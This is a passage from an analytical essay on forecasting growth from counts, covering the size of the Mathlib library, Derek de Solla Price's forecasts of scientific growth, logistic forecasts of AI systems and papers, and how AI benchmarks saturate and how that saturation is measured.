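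A made-up series with similar features shows how much this could matter. Suppose the new repository has 500 files at month 18, 4,000 at month 30 and 9,700 at month 60, with steady growth after month 30. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of 4.1 and forecasts 67,000 files for month 60. Its root-mean-square error over the last 30 months is about 26,000, close to the 23,896 that Rovai found.

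In the same made-up series, a forecast of no new files after month 30 would have an error of about 3,400. The formula with a ceiling had an error of 3,279 on the real data. The real monthly counts would change these figures somewhat, but the formula with a ceiling may have been little better than assuming no growth. It beat the power law because the power law projected the import into the future.

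Rovai's file count also measures files added rather than the library's current size. He doesn't subtract deleted files, so splitting or moving a file can raise the total. In November 2025 the library contained about 7,200 Lean files, according to a reply to van Doorn (2025) in *2 million*. Even allowing for another half-year of growth, that is well below Rovai's total of 9,762.

### The comparison without the import

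One way to avoid counting files translated from Lean 3 as growth is to compare the Lean 4 library with the earlier Lean 3 library. The Lean community's retrospective gives the size of the Lean 3 library at the end of 2020 and 2021, before the main port began. Counts from late 2025 cover the Lean 4 library, which by then included the old material and everything people had added since.

The table repeats the held-out test in simplified form. Each forecast comes from a curve through the 2020 and 2021 totals, and the power law starts in mid-2017. The late-2025 number of theorems comes from *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025), and the other late-2025 totals come from van Doorn's post and the replies to it.

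| Count | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | Late 2025 | Straight line | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 455,152 | 745,259 | 2.0 million | 1.85 million | 2.49 million | 4.91 million |
| Lines without blanks and comments | 284,441 | 473,644 | 1.25 million | 1.20 million | 1.66 million | 3.36 million |
| Files | 1,498 | 2,329 | 7,208 | 5,520 | 6,880 | 12,690 |
| Theorems | 44,038 | 72,847 | 230,000 | 182,000 | 247,000 | 490,000 |

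The exponential is the worst forecast in every row, at 1.8 to 2.7 times too high. The straight line is best for both line counts, and the power law is best for files and theorems. Commelin's view that growth had become linear therefore held up well for the quantity he examined.

The results for files and theorems are less reliable. The average file shrank from about 320 lines in 2021 to 267 in 2025, so part of the growth in the number of files probably comes from people splitting long ones. The number of theorems depends heavily on the counting rule, and the rule may have changed along with the language.

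If the library's growth were levelling off, people should be adding fewer lines each year, although two points are too few to determine a curve with a ceiling. People added 290,000 lines in 2021 and then about 309,000 a year until May 2024, when Testa counted 1,477,829. From then until late 2025 they added 306,000 a year if the final total was 1.93 million, as a reply to van Doorn put it, or 360,000 if it was 2 million, as van Doorn did. Growth may have been slightly faster, because in July 2024 maintainers deleted a large batch of lines that linked old names to new ones. Mennicken likewise found that the library had grown at a fairly consistent rate since the port.

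So the line totals show no sign of levelling off up to late 2025. Rovai reports a visible bend in cumulative commits during the last twelve months of his data, which run to April 2026. The line totals would miss most of that bend. A proper test would use monthly counts from both versions, several cut-off dates, and all the candidate curves, including the straight line.

### Growth of other software

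Open-source software provides a longer record for comparison. In *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016) analysed 404 million lines of code from 1,218 open-source projects and nine closed products. They calculated the compound annual growth rate of each from its first and last size. The median was 21% a year, and they put the average doubling time at about 42 months. In a separate set of large systems from earlier publications, the median was 16%, and rates ranged from 7% a year for a program that looks up Internet addresses to 65% for the core of the Linux operating system between 1994 and 1999.

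Mathlib grew about 29% a year from the end of 2021 to late 2025, faster than the median project. But its growth was close to linear, so its annual growth rate fell from 64% in 2021 to between 16% and 18% now. The Archive of Formal Proofs grew 16% a year over the past decade, slower than the median.

Hatton and colleagues used a compound growth rate, calculated from a project's starting and ending sizes, because the growth they observed was so irregular. Any growth curve has such a rate, so it isn't evidence that software grows exponentially. A project that starts with 50,000 lines and adds 50,000 a year grows in a straight line, but its compound growth rate over ten years is 27% a year. They included only projects with at least 50,000 lines and more than a year of history, which leaves out the many that people abandoned early.

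Studies that did examine the shape of the growth curve disagree. In the work that Hatton and colleagues review, an early study of Linux found that its core grew faster than linearly for several years. A study of more than 6,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge found that average growth was linear or slowing, but a significant share of projects kept accelerating.

### Reviewers as the limit

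A plausible cause of Mathlib's nearly constant growth is the limited time maintainers have for review. A maintainer has to approve each proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the library. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, but people still have to judge whether the definitions are well designed and work with the rest of the library. Most maintainers do this alongside teaching and other duties.

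The number of maintainers rose from 23 at the end of 2021 to 28 in January 2025, according to Rothgang (2025) in *Scaling mathlib*, then fell to 26 by that October. This is an increase of only 13% in almost four years, although Baanen and colleagues write that the number keeps growing steadily. Over the same period, the total number of people who had ever contributed rose from 209 to about 650. A second group of experienced reviewers takes on some of the work and gives a first approval to about one in three of the pull requests that maintainers accept.

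If contributors propose p items a year and reviewers can handle c, the library grows at

dN/dt = min(p, c)

As long as c is constant and p is larger, the library grows in a straight line, however fast proposals increase. The surplus, p − c, joins a queue. This explanation predicts a long queue, whereas a library running out of new mathematics should have a short one, because people would have less to propose.

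Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests to Mathlib in 2025 and found that the number was growing steadily. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* puts the backlog at around 300, probably because many open pull requests are waiting for their contributors rather than for a reviewer. It calls the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth and sets a target of answering 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026. The idea that reviewers limit Mathlib's growth fits the data better than Rovai's idea that each discovery makes others redundant, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

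AI tools account for part of the rise in open pull requests, according to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. Other open-source projects have the same problem. The developers of the game engine Godot (2026) say that they have too few qualified reviewers and that AI-generated code has made their backlog worse. People who sort incoming pull requests for the machine-learning library PyTorch also reported a sharp increase (PyTorch, *PR Count increase as of May 2026*, 2026).

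One proposed solution is to put AI-written mathematics in a separate library. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, thinks current tools could probably develop whole topics from the existing literature, though with proofs ten times as long as they need to be. He adds that most maintainers seem "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib itself. Another proposal is to use AI to speed up reviews. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, offers a tool for this. The benchmark *MathlibPR* uses Mathlib's past pull requests to test whether language models can judge which are ready to merge.

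A separate library with lower standards could grow very quickly without changing Mathlib's own total, so adding the two together would create a structural break in the count. Faster reviews would raise c, and Mathlib could then grow rapidly for a while by clearing its backlog. In both cases, lines of code would be a poor measure of how much new mathematics the libraries contain, especially if the new proofs are ten times too long.

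## How past forecasts from counts have turned out

Science as a whole is old enough to test a long forecast, unlike Mathlib. In 1951, Price began forecasting from counts of papers, and enough time has passed to compare most of his forecasts with what happened. The forecasts about AI research are much newer, so the comparison covers only their first few years.

### Price's forecast for 1971

For physics, Price used *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new papers. The total number of papers it had summarised had doubled every ten or eleven years in normal times. In 1951 he concluded that the number of research physicists, or the size of a scientific library, would be just under four times as large in twenty years if growth continued at the same rate and no war interrupted it.

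Price's forecast was 10% to 25% too high. In four large databases of publications (Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions), the cumulative total for the physical and technical sciences grew about 6% a year from the end of the Second World War to 2018. At that rate, a library would have become 3.2 times as large by 1971, while Price's doubling times imply a factor of 3.5 to 4.

The 6% is an average over seven decades and covers more than physics, so this grade is only rough. Counting people gives a similar result. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) reports that American universities awarded about 100 physics doctorates a year in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970, which is also growth by a factor of 3.2 every twenty years.

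### Price's forecasts of levelling off

Price's 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* made him famous for a different forecast, that the growth of science would inevitably level off. Merton and Garfield point out in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* that he cared less about the exponential growth than about its logistic character. Price reasoned that science had already grown by five orders of magnitude and that another two would leave more scientists than people. "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*).

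The "less than a century" estimate rests on a hundredfold increase, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years if science doubles every 10 to 15 years. Counting from 1963, the deadline falls between 2029 and 2063. Price was much less definite about when growth would begin to slow. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him as writing that "perhaps" it already had.

Price wrote in 1965 that science in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had since about 1950 been growing more slowly than it used to. His rule was that levelling off takes three doubling periods, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" there 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995. But he expected science worldwide to keep doubling at its usual rate, because developing countries would make up the difference.

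His critics mostly assess the 1963 version of his forecast. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, call it "strikingly false", since mainstream journals now publish about 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. They attribute the continued growth to the spread of universities that combine teaching with research. As higher education expanded around the world, more people and institutions could do science, which in terms of the logistic equation means that the ceiling kept rising.

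Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim also find that publications are still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. In an excerpt posted by Digital Scholarship, they list the rise of China and the spread of science to new places among the possible causes. But Price himself expected growth close to this in 1965, and his forecast for the world was right. The cumulative total of publications in the four databases has doubled every 14 years since 1952, within his range of 10 to 15.

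Baker and colleagues describe Price's doomsday as a decline in new discoveries and a shortage of high-quality science. Either could happen while scientists publish 3.5 million papers a year, so counting papers can't fully settle the dispute.

### The case for Price

Goodstein, a physicist, argues that Price was right and that exponential growth ended around 1970. His best evidence is the number of American physics doctorates. That number would have reached about 10,000 a year by 1994 if the earlier trend had continued, but it had stayed near 1,000 for over two decades.

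His other example is scientific journals. Price had plotted the cumulative number founded, which grew tenfold every fifty years. Extending the line gives a million journals by 2000, and Goodstein counted about 40,000 in 1994. The 25-fold gap doesn't measure the forecast's error, because the million includes journals that had closed and the 40,000 does not.

Most of the gap may come from that mismatch. A line that reaches a million in 2000 and grows tenfold every fifty years passes 200,000 in 1965. That year, Price used 30,000 as an example of how many journals might still be publishing, and noted that most journals with only one or two issues never publish again. If his example was realistic, the line was already nearly seven times the number of active journals. The later slowdown would then account for the remaining factor of about four.

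The evidence on Price's forecast for the leading countries is mixed. Goodstein reports that the number of academic researchers in the United States and inflation-adjusted federal research funding each doubled between 1970 and 1994. That is slower than Price's doubling time of 10 to 15 years, but growth did not break down.

British science did not slow down when Price's forecast implied it would. The cumulative number of British publications in the Dimensions database grew 6.8% a year in the decade or so before 1959, 8.7% a year from 1959 to 1983, and 6.4% a year from then until 2016. If Britain was one of the European countries Price had in mind, its growth should have been fading by the 1970s. Better coverage of recent publications than of older ones could exaggerate these rates, but the effect would have to be large to hide a breakdown in growth.

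Price never forecast a halt to world science by now, and at least one series in one leading country levelled off when he expected. But his defenders can't claim that the leading countries as a group levelled off then.

### Three modern growth rates for science

How accurate Price was also depends on how one measures science. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) sorted the 756 million references in 38.5 million papers, published from 1980 to 2012, by the year of the cited work, going back to 1650. They then looked for when the growth rate changed.

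The number of cited works grew in three phases, by 0.45% a year until about 1750, 2.35% a year until the 1920s, and 8.13% a year until about 2000. The growth rate seems to have at least tripled from each phase to the next. The curve falls steeply after about 2000, but only because researchers had not yet had time to cite the newest work.

The modern rate is much higher than the rates for publications themselves.

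| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| References, by year of the cited work | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 8.9 years |
| Yearly publications in Web of Science | 1980–2012 | 2.96% | 23.7 years |
| Cumulative publications in four databases | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

References overstate growth because researchers lose interest in old work. Suppose the number of publications grows at a continuous rate g, and the chance of citing a work falls at a rate a for each year of its age. The references made in year T to works from year s are then proportional to

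e^(gs) · e^(−a(T − s))

As s increases, this grows at a rate of g + a. If publications grow 5% a year and interest fades by 3% a year, references grow about 8% a year. A fading rate of 3% is modest, since Price's estimate that a paper's citation rate halves in ten years implies almost 7%, at least for the first decade.

The Web of Science figure is probably too low, because the database covers only selected journals. Bornmann and Mutz suspect that it contains only a small part of the literature. But changes in coverage can also make growth look faster. They cite a study that found a 34% rise in the database's articles between 2000 and 2008, of which only 17 percentage points reflected growth in science and the rest came from wider journal coverage.

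The 5.08% figure comes from a broader set of sources, some of which include many more books and conference papers. It also covers a longer period, including the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. It is the growth rate of a cumulative total, which reflects a slowdown in new output only after a delay.

Counts of cited references show science doubling faster than Price expected. Web of Science counts show that growth had slowed considerably by the end of the twentieth century, much as he warned. Growth in the cumulative totals falls within his range. These totals are the most comparable to his forecast because he also plotted cumulative totals, but someone who looked only at one of the other rows could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

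The three accelerating phases are also uncertain, because growth in the four databases was fastest in the nineteenth century. It was 2.9% a year up to the early nineteenth century, 5.6% from 1815 to 1882, 3.8% from then until 1952, and 5.1% afterwards. Both methods record early science poorly, so neither is a good basis for predicting that growth will speed up again.

### Jin and colleagues on the current wave of AI

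Jin and colleagues made a forecast about AI itself by fitting their sum of logistic curves, with three waves, to Our World in Data's running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. As a check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the running total of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The last two columns of the table follow from their fitted parameters.

| Series | Fitted ceiling | Date of fastest growth | Level of the curve in 2023 | Most added in a year |
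|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known AI systems, third wave | 1,665 | 2024.5 | About 690 | 96 |
| AI papers on arXiv | 388,933 | 2024.9 | About 137,000 | 31,500 |

According to one forecast, the current wave will fade away around 2035–2040 if no fundamental innovation arrives. At that point in the model, the curve reaches about 97% of its ceiling and yearly additions have fallen to about a tenth of their peak.

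The forecast for the number of new systems has been close so far. The curve implies 95 new systems in 2024 and 96 in 2025. Epoch's count of notable models, the nearest current equivalent, was 98 and 95 for those years in Stanford HAI's snapshot. If the later revision holds and the 2025 total rises to 109, the forecast for that year was still only 12% too low.

A forecast of about 95 systems every year would have done just as well as the logistic curve. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so two years near the predicted peak can't show whether there is a peak. Later years will be a much better test, because the curve implies about 85 new systems in 2028 and only about 70 in 2030.

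The forecast for papers has already proved wrong. It implied that yearly AI papers would rise by 32% from 2022 to 2025 and then begin to fall. Computer science papers on arXiv rose by 95% over those three years, and January 2026 had at least 9% more entries, including cross-lists, than January 2025.

Computer science is a fair stand-in for the growth rate of AI papers, because the eight topics that Jin and colleagues name, from computer vision to software engineering, all belong to it. It is a poor guide to the number of papers, because Jin and colleagues must have used a narrower definition of an AI paper than the AI Index did. Their curve gives about 16,000 papers in 2020, less than half of the AI Index's count for that year. This narrower set could have grown more slowly than computer science as a whole, but that is unlikely, since people were not leaving AI for other parts of the field.

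### How firm the fitted ceilings are

Both fitted curves put the moment of fastest growth within two years of the last data point. Logistic fits tend to do this when the data stop too early, whatever the true date. The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than Jin and colleagues suggest, because the same bias could have affected both.

The results for individual topics are also hard to reconcile with the total. According to the fitted curves, the eight topics accounted for about 90% of AI papers in 2023, but their ceilings sum to 274,400, only 71% of the ceiling for the total. For both to be right, papers on other topics would have to grow from about 13,000 to about 115,000. More likely, the data don't determine the ceilings very well.

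The comparison of models also does not establish that there is a ceiling. For well-known systems, the sum of logistic curves had an AIC of 168.55 and a log-periodic power law had 168.88, a negligible difference. The log-periodic power law, which analysts often apply to financial bubbles, adds oscillations to growth towards a critical date. The plain exponential did far worse, but it had to fit seventy years that included two slumps, so its poor fit is little evidence about growth since 2012. Jin and colleagues also scored every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, with no held-out years.

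The published uncertainty is much too small. Jin and colleagues calculate 95% ranges from how far past data scatter around the curve, which is only about four systems. With 60 data points, their formula gives a range of one or two systems on either side of the 2040 forecast of about 1,700. This range doesn't account for the main risk, which is that the ceiling is wrong.

### From fewer papers to no singularity

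Jin and colleagues' curves, even if perfect, would not justify their conclusion that a technological singularity, in which superintelligent AI sets off runaway progress, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The curves show how many systems and papers appear, while the singularity concerns what the systems can do. A field could release fewer systems each year because each one costs more and does more, so the fall in the number of notable models after 2023 does not by itself suggest that newer models were less capable. The surge in papers since 2022 does not justify inferring a singularity either.

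The forecast's main condition is that no fundamental innovation occurs. People who expect a singularity usually think that AI systems will produce such innovations themselves, so the forecast leaves out the scenario it is supposed to assess. This condition also makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth after 2040 to an innovation.

Jin and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on counting research. They fit logistic curves to the number of internet users and to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips, and infer that data and computing power, which are both inputs to AI systems, will become bottlenecks after 2035. The number of internet users has to stop growing once everyone is online, but those users will keep producing data. Developers can also buy more chips when chips stop improving. Whether AI progress will slow depends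 on how strongly capability responds to data and computing power, and neither curve measures that response.

### The Metaculus question on AI papers

The most accurate forecast in this section was also the easiest to make. The forecasting website Metaculus (2019) asked how many AI papers arXiv would publish in 2019. The median forecast from 42 forecasters was 27,360, about 1% above the actual count of 27,050. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the count would fall between 24,780 and 29,890.

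The question opened on 12 August, when 61% of the year had passed, and closed on 31 October, when 83% had. Forecasters could count the papers already on the site and had to predict only the rest. If papers arrived evenly through the year, about 10,500 were still to come when the question opened and 4,500 when it closed.

The forecasters were rather cautious relative to the number of papers still to be counted. Their middle range extended about 2,500 papers on either side of the median, almost a quarter of the number remaining when the question opened and more than half of the number remaining when it closed. Perhaps few of them had checked the running count. One question can't show whether they were underconfident in general, and it is even weaker evidence of how well they would have forecast 2024.

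### Horizon, breaks and ceilings

Short forecasts are usually safer, but length alone doesn't explain which forecasts held. Price's doubling rate for world science held for more than fifty years, while Jin and colleagues' curve for papers failed within two. This is partly because Price gave a range. Doubling every 10 to 15 years means growth by a factor of between 12 and 39 from 1965 to 2018, and the actual rate gives about 14. A range that wide is imprecise, but it is still useful for planning a library.

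Structural breaks, where the growth rate itself changes, cause larger forecast errors than a long horizon does alone. A forecast made in 1882 by extending the growth rate of the previous decades to 1952 would have been 3.4 times too high for total publications. A forecast made in 1952 by extending the slower rate to 2018 would have been less than half the true total.

A break in the trend probably also misled Jin and colleagues. The number of computer science papers on arXiv grew slowly from 2020 to 2022 and then much faster. Their data ended in 2023, so the slow years were close to the end of the series, where fitting a logistic curve can easily make a slowdown look like the approach to a peak.

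Finally, it matters whether the forecaster assumed a ceiling or observed one. Price's limit was real, since there can't be more scientists than people. According to The New York Review of Books, scientific workers already made up about 2% of the labour force when his book appeared. That left room for fiftyfold growth, which takes 56 to 85 years at his doubling rates. The limit rules out endless exponential growth in the number of scientists, but it is compatible with a slowdown that starts in 1970 or in 2030. It doesn't cap the number of papers, because each scientist can publish more.

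By 1994, the yearly number of American physics doctorates had been flat for more than twenty years, so a forecaster did not need to fit a curve with a ceiling to doubt that the earlier growth would return. The number of AI papers has not yet reached a similar plateau, since the slowdown of 2020–2022 lasted only two years.

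## Reading the growth and saturation of benchmarks

Benchmarks produce two growth curves that are easy to confuse: the number of benchmarks, which has no obvious ceiling, and the best score on a particular benchmark, which cannot exceed 100%. When the best models approach full marks on existing tests, researchers write harder ones, so the number of benchmarks can keep rising after scores on many of them have stopped improving.

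### How many benchmarks there are

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed history. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results. Researchers created new language benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, then slowed in 2020. The number of benchmarks with any new results peaked that year, at 432 for language and 1,100 for vision. The data end in mid-2022, so some benchmarks that seemed abandoned by then may have received new results later.

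A count of benchmarks greatly overstates how many tests researchers regularly use. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The most popular 22% of the language datasets that first appeared in 2018 featured in as many papers as all the rest combined. Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. The popular ones tended to cover more kinds of task, and 35% had their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did.

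Newer counts show that growth picked up around 2023, but they differ on what happened next. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) uses a registry kept by the company Evidently AI and finds that the number of new benchmarks surged in 2023 and stayed high through 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmark papers rose from 10.07% of papers at 22 conferences in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025. Multiplying those shares by the yearly totals gives an increase from about 1,700 papers to 3,300. The number nearly doubled even though the 2025 data were incomplete, but the share could change once the missing papers are added.

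*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks. The number of new ones each year rose 307% in 2023, fell 18% in 2024, and fell more steeply in 2025. The 2024 count was still more than three times the 2022 count. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* interprets the decline as a shift from writing benchmarks to maintaining them. But catalogues take time to add recent work, so the 2025 count may rise.

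Another recent list shows how a sampling rule can create apparent growth. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) collected 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 49 dated from before 2023, while 344 came from 2023 to 2025, or about 115 a year, and 129 came from 2026 alone. The counts rise sharply after 2022, but the list's largest source was a set of award-winning or specially featured conference papers from 2023 to 2026, so earlier papers of the same kind could not get onto the list that way. The list was meant for comparing what benchmarks test and can't be used to estimate how fast their number grows.

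### How scores rise and stall

A benchmark's record score doesn't always follow a neat S-curve. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks into three groups by shape, using a neural network that places similar curves together. They included only histories with at least five entries over at least a year.

| Shape of the record score over time | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
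| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a long stall | 378 | 35% |
| A stall, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

Researchers who studied the histories of benchmark scores concluded that progress on individual tasks is hard to predict. More than a fifth of the histories stalled and then jumped, so a forecaster could not safely assume that a stalled score had reached its ceiling. A score can stall because the benchmark is saturated, because the technology is stuck, or because researchers have lost interest.

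Some of the jumps may not be real. In a check of 20 datasets, Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code had captured about a third of the papers with record results. If a site misses several small improvements in a row, a steady climb looks like a stall followed by a jump. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365. With sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

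The usable range of a benchmark can be narrower than 0% to 100%. A model that guesses on a test with two equally common answers will score about 50%, so a score of 75% is only halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Mislabelled answers can put the real ceiling below 100%, so a score that levels off at 94% may be limited by errors in the answer key.

### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable. To measure this, they compare the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the error expected from a test of that size.

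Let s₁ and s₅ be the two models' scores, written as fractions, and n the number of test items. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

The gap in standard errors is R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

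The exponent α sets how much a test's size affects the index. In ordinary sampling theory it is 1, but the index uses 0.5 by default, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose this value because some of their benchmarks have a few dozen items and others have hundreds of thousands. With the full sample size, the largest tests would have tiny sampling errors and would almost never count as saturated.

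The choice makes a big difference. Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth 0.93 on a test of 1,000 items.

| α | Effective number of items | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 32 | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

The same two scores can therefore indicate a nearly useless benchmark or a healthy one. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on these settings. The ranking of benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.88 when α changed from 0.5 to 0 and 0.92 when it changed to 1. But only 23% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five levels when α changed to 0, and 18% when it changed to 1. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48% in the same level. They note that most benchmarks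 moved only to a neighbouring level, but the one in the example skips a level when α changes from 0.5 to 1.

Raising α to 1 can only lower a benchmark's index, so the count of 29 could not rise and would probably fall sharply. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how close two benchmarks are to saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The labels also don't match an ordinary significance test. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. If the leader scores 95% and the fifth model 91.3%, the default α still puts the 1,000-item benchmark in the "high" group, although the gap is more than three ordinary standard errors. With α = 1, the original example counts as "low", even though its gap of 1.88 standard errors is just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

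The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum possible score either, since it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks more like stagnation, where the top models are close together but the task is unfinished. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is a much clearer case of saturation, with its top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%, but its index is lower, at 0.92. By contrast, the top models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, are 11.4 points apart, and its index is 0.22.

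### What made some benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues tested several features that people expect to protect a benchmark. Most made no clear difference:

- Keeping the test questions private didn't help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.
- Tests with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests.
- Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.
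- Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the gap.

Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated, but they also tended to be older. In a regression that included all these features, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

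The result for the number of items follows partly from how the index is defined. A larger n lowers the standard error, which lowers S even if the models' scores stay the same. In the example above, increasing the test from 1,000 to 4,000 items would reduce the default index from 0.89 to 0.80. The advice to write more questions is sound, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely. But the regression is weak evidence that large tests slow the models' convergence.

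The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is also weak. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If every benchmark took several years to saturate, the difference should be much larger. Newer benchmarks may be saturating sooner, or the old ones in the sample may be unusually slow to saturate. The selection rules favoured tests still in use, which would exclude many that had saturated and been abandoned.

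### Recent lifespans

Individual benchmarks show more clearly how quickly scores can rise. The MATH collection of competition problems came out in March 2021, when the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. By 2025, the best score on MATH-500, a subset of those problems, was 99.2%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

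Some of that rise may not come from better models, because the test also changed. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If some of the old answers were wrong, the original test had a ceiling below 100%, and earlier models might have scored higher on the corrected version.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI cites the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare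 with other models, and by that measure the benchmark was still far from saturated.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at or near release | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 99.2% on a subset, 2025 | About 4 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% on a corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

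El Filali and Bedar (2026) claim in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that benchmark life cycles have shrunk from years to months, which fits this pattern. They give no measurements to support the claim, and three examples can't establish a trend, especially when two of them attracted attention because their scores rose so fast.

Comparing the lifespans of old and new benchmarks can also mislead if only saturated benchmarks are counted. Suppose benchmarks have always lasted between one and five years, spread evenly, for an average of three. Of those released exactly two years ago, only the ones with lifespans of one to two years could have saturated already, and their average is 1.5. A forecaster who looked only at saturated benchmarks would conclude that lifespans had halved, even though nothing had changed. To avoid this error, researchers have to include unsaturated benchmarks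 and record how long each has lasted so far.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, do include unsaturated tests. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' abilities, and counted a benchmark as solved once a model reached 80%. Models had solved 27 of them. Of the 25 unsolved, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had solved nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but this overstates their result. At most 37 of the 52 benchmarks were released before 2025, and ten of those were unsolved, which is at least 27%.

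Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. Deveci and Ataman found that developers often dropped a benchmark once their models did well on it, and adopted new ones that were still difficult. A list of the benchmarks in current use will therefore tend to contain solved old benchmarks and unsolved new ones, even if benchmark lifespans stay the same.

### What a shorter lifespan can mean

Even if benchmarks really are saturating sooner, faster progress is only one possible cause.

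New tests may simply start out easier. On a logistic curve with growth rate r, the time for a score to rise from a starting value s to 95% is

[ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(s/(1 − s))] / r

Compared with a test that starts at 80%, a test that starts at 10% lasts 3.3 times as long and one that starts at 0.1% lasts 6.3 times as long, if models improve at the same rate. Comparisons of lifespans should therefore account for starting scores. El Filali and Bedar recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 had low starting scores, so those scores are unlikely to explain a short lifespan for either test.

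Developers may also train their models for a particular test. As Barres and colleagues point out, once something can be measured, developers can make it a priority and "hill-climb" on it, making repeated small changes to raise the score. The model may then improve more at that style of question than at the wider skill. Deveci and Ataman observed that scores often drop when a harder test of the same skill appears, but a harder test would lower scores even without targeted training. A better check is to test the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If scores on the new questions are much lower, the old scores probably exaggerated the skill.

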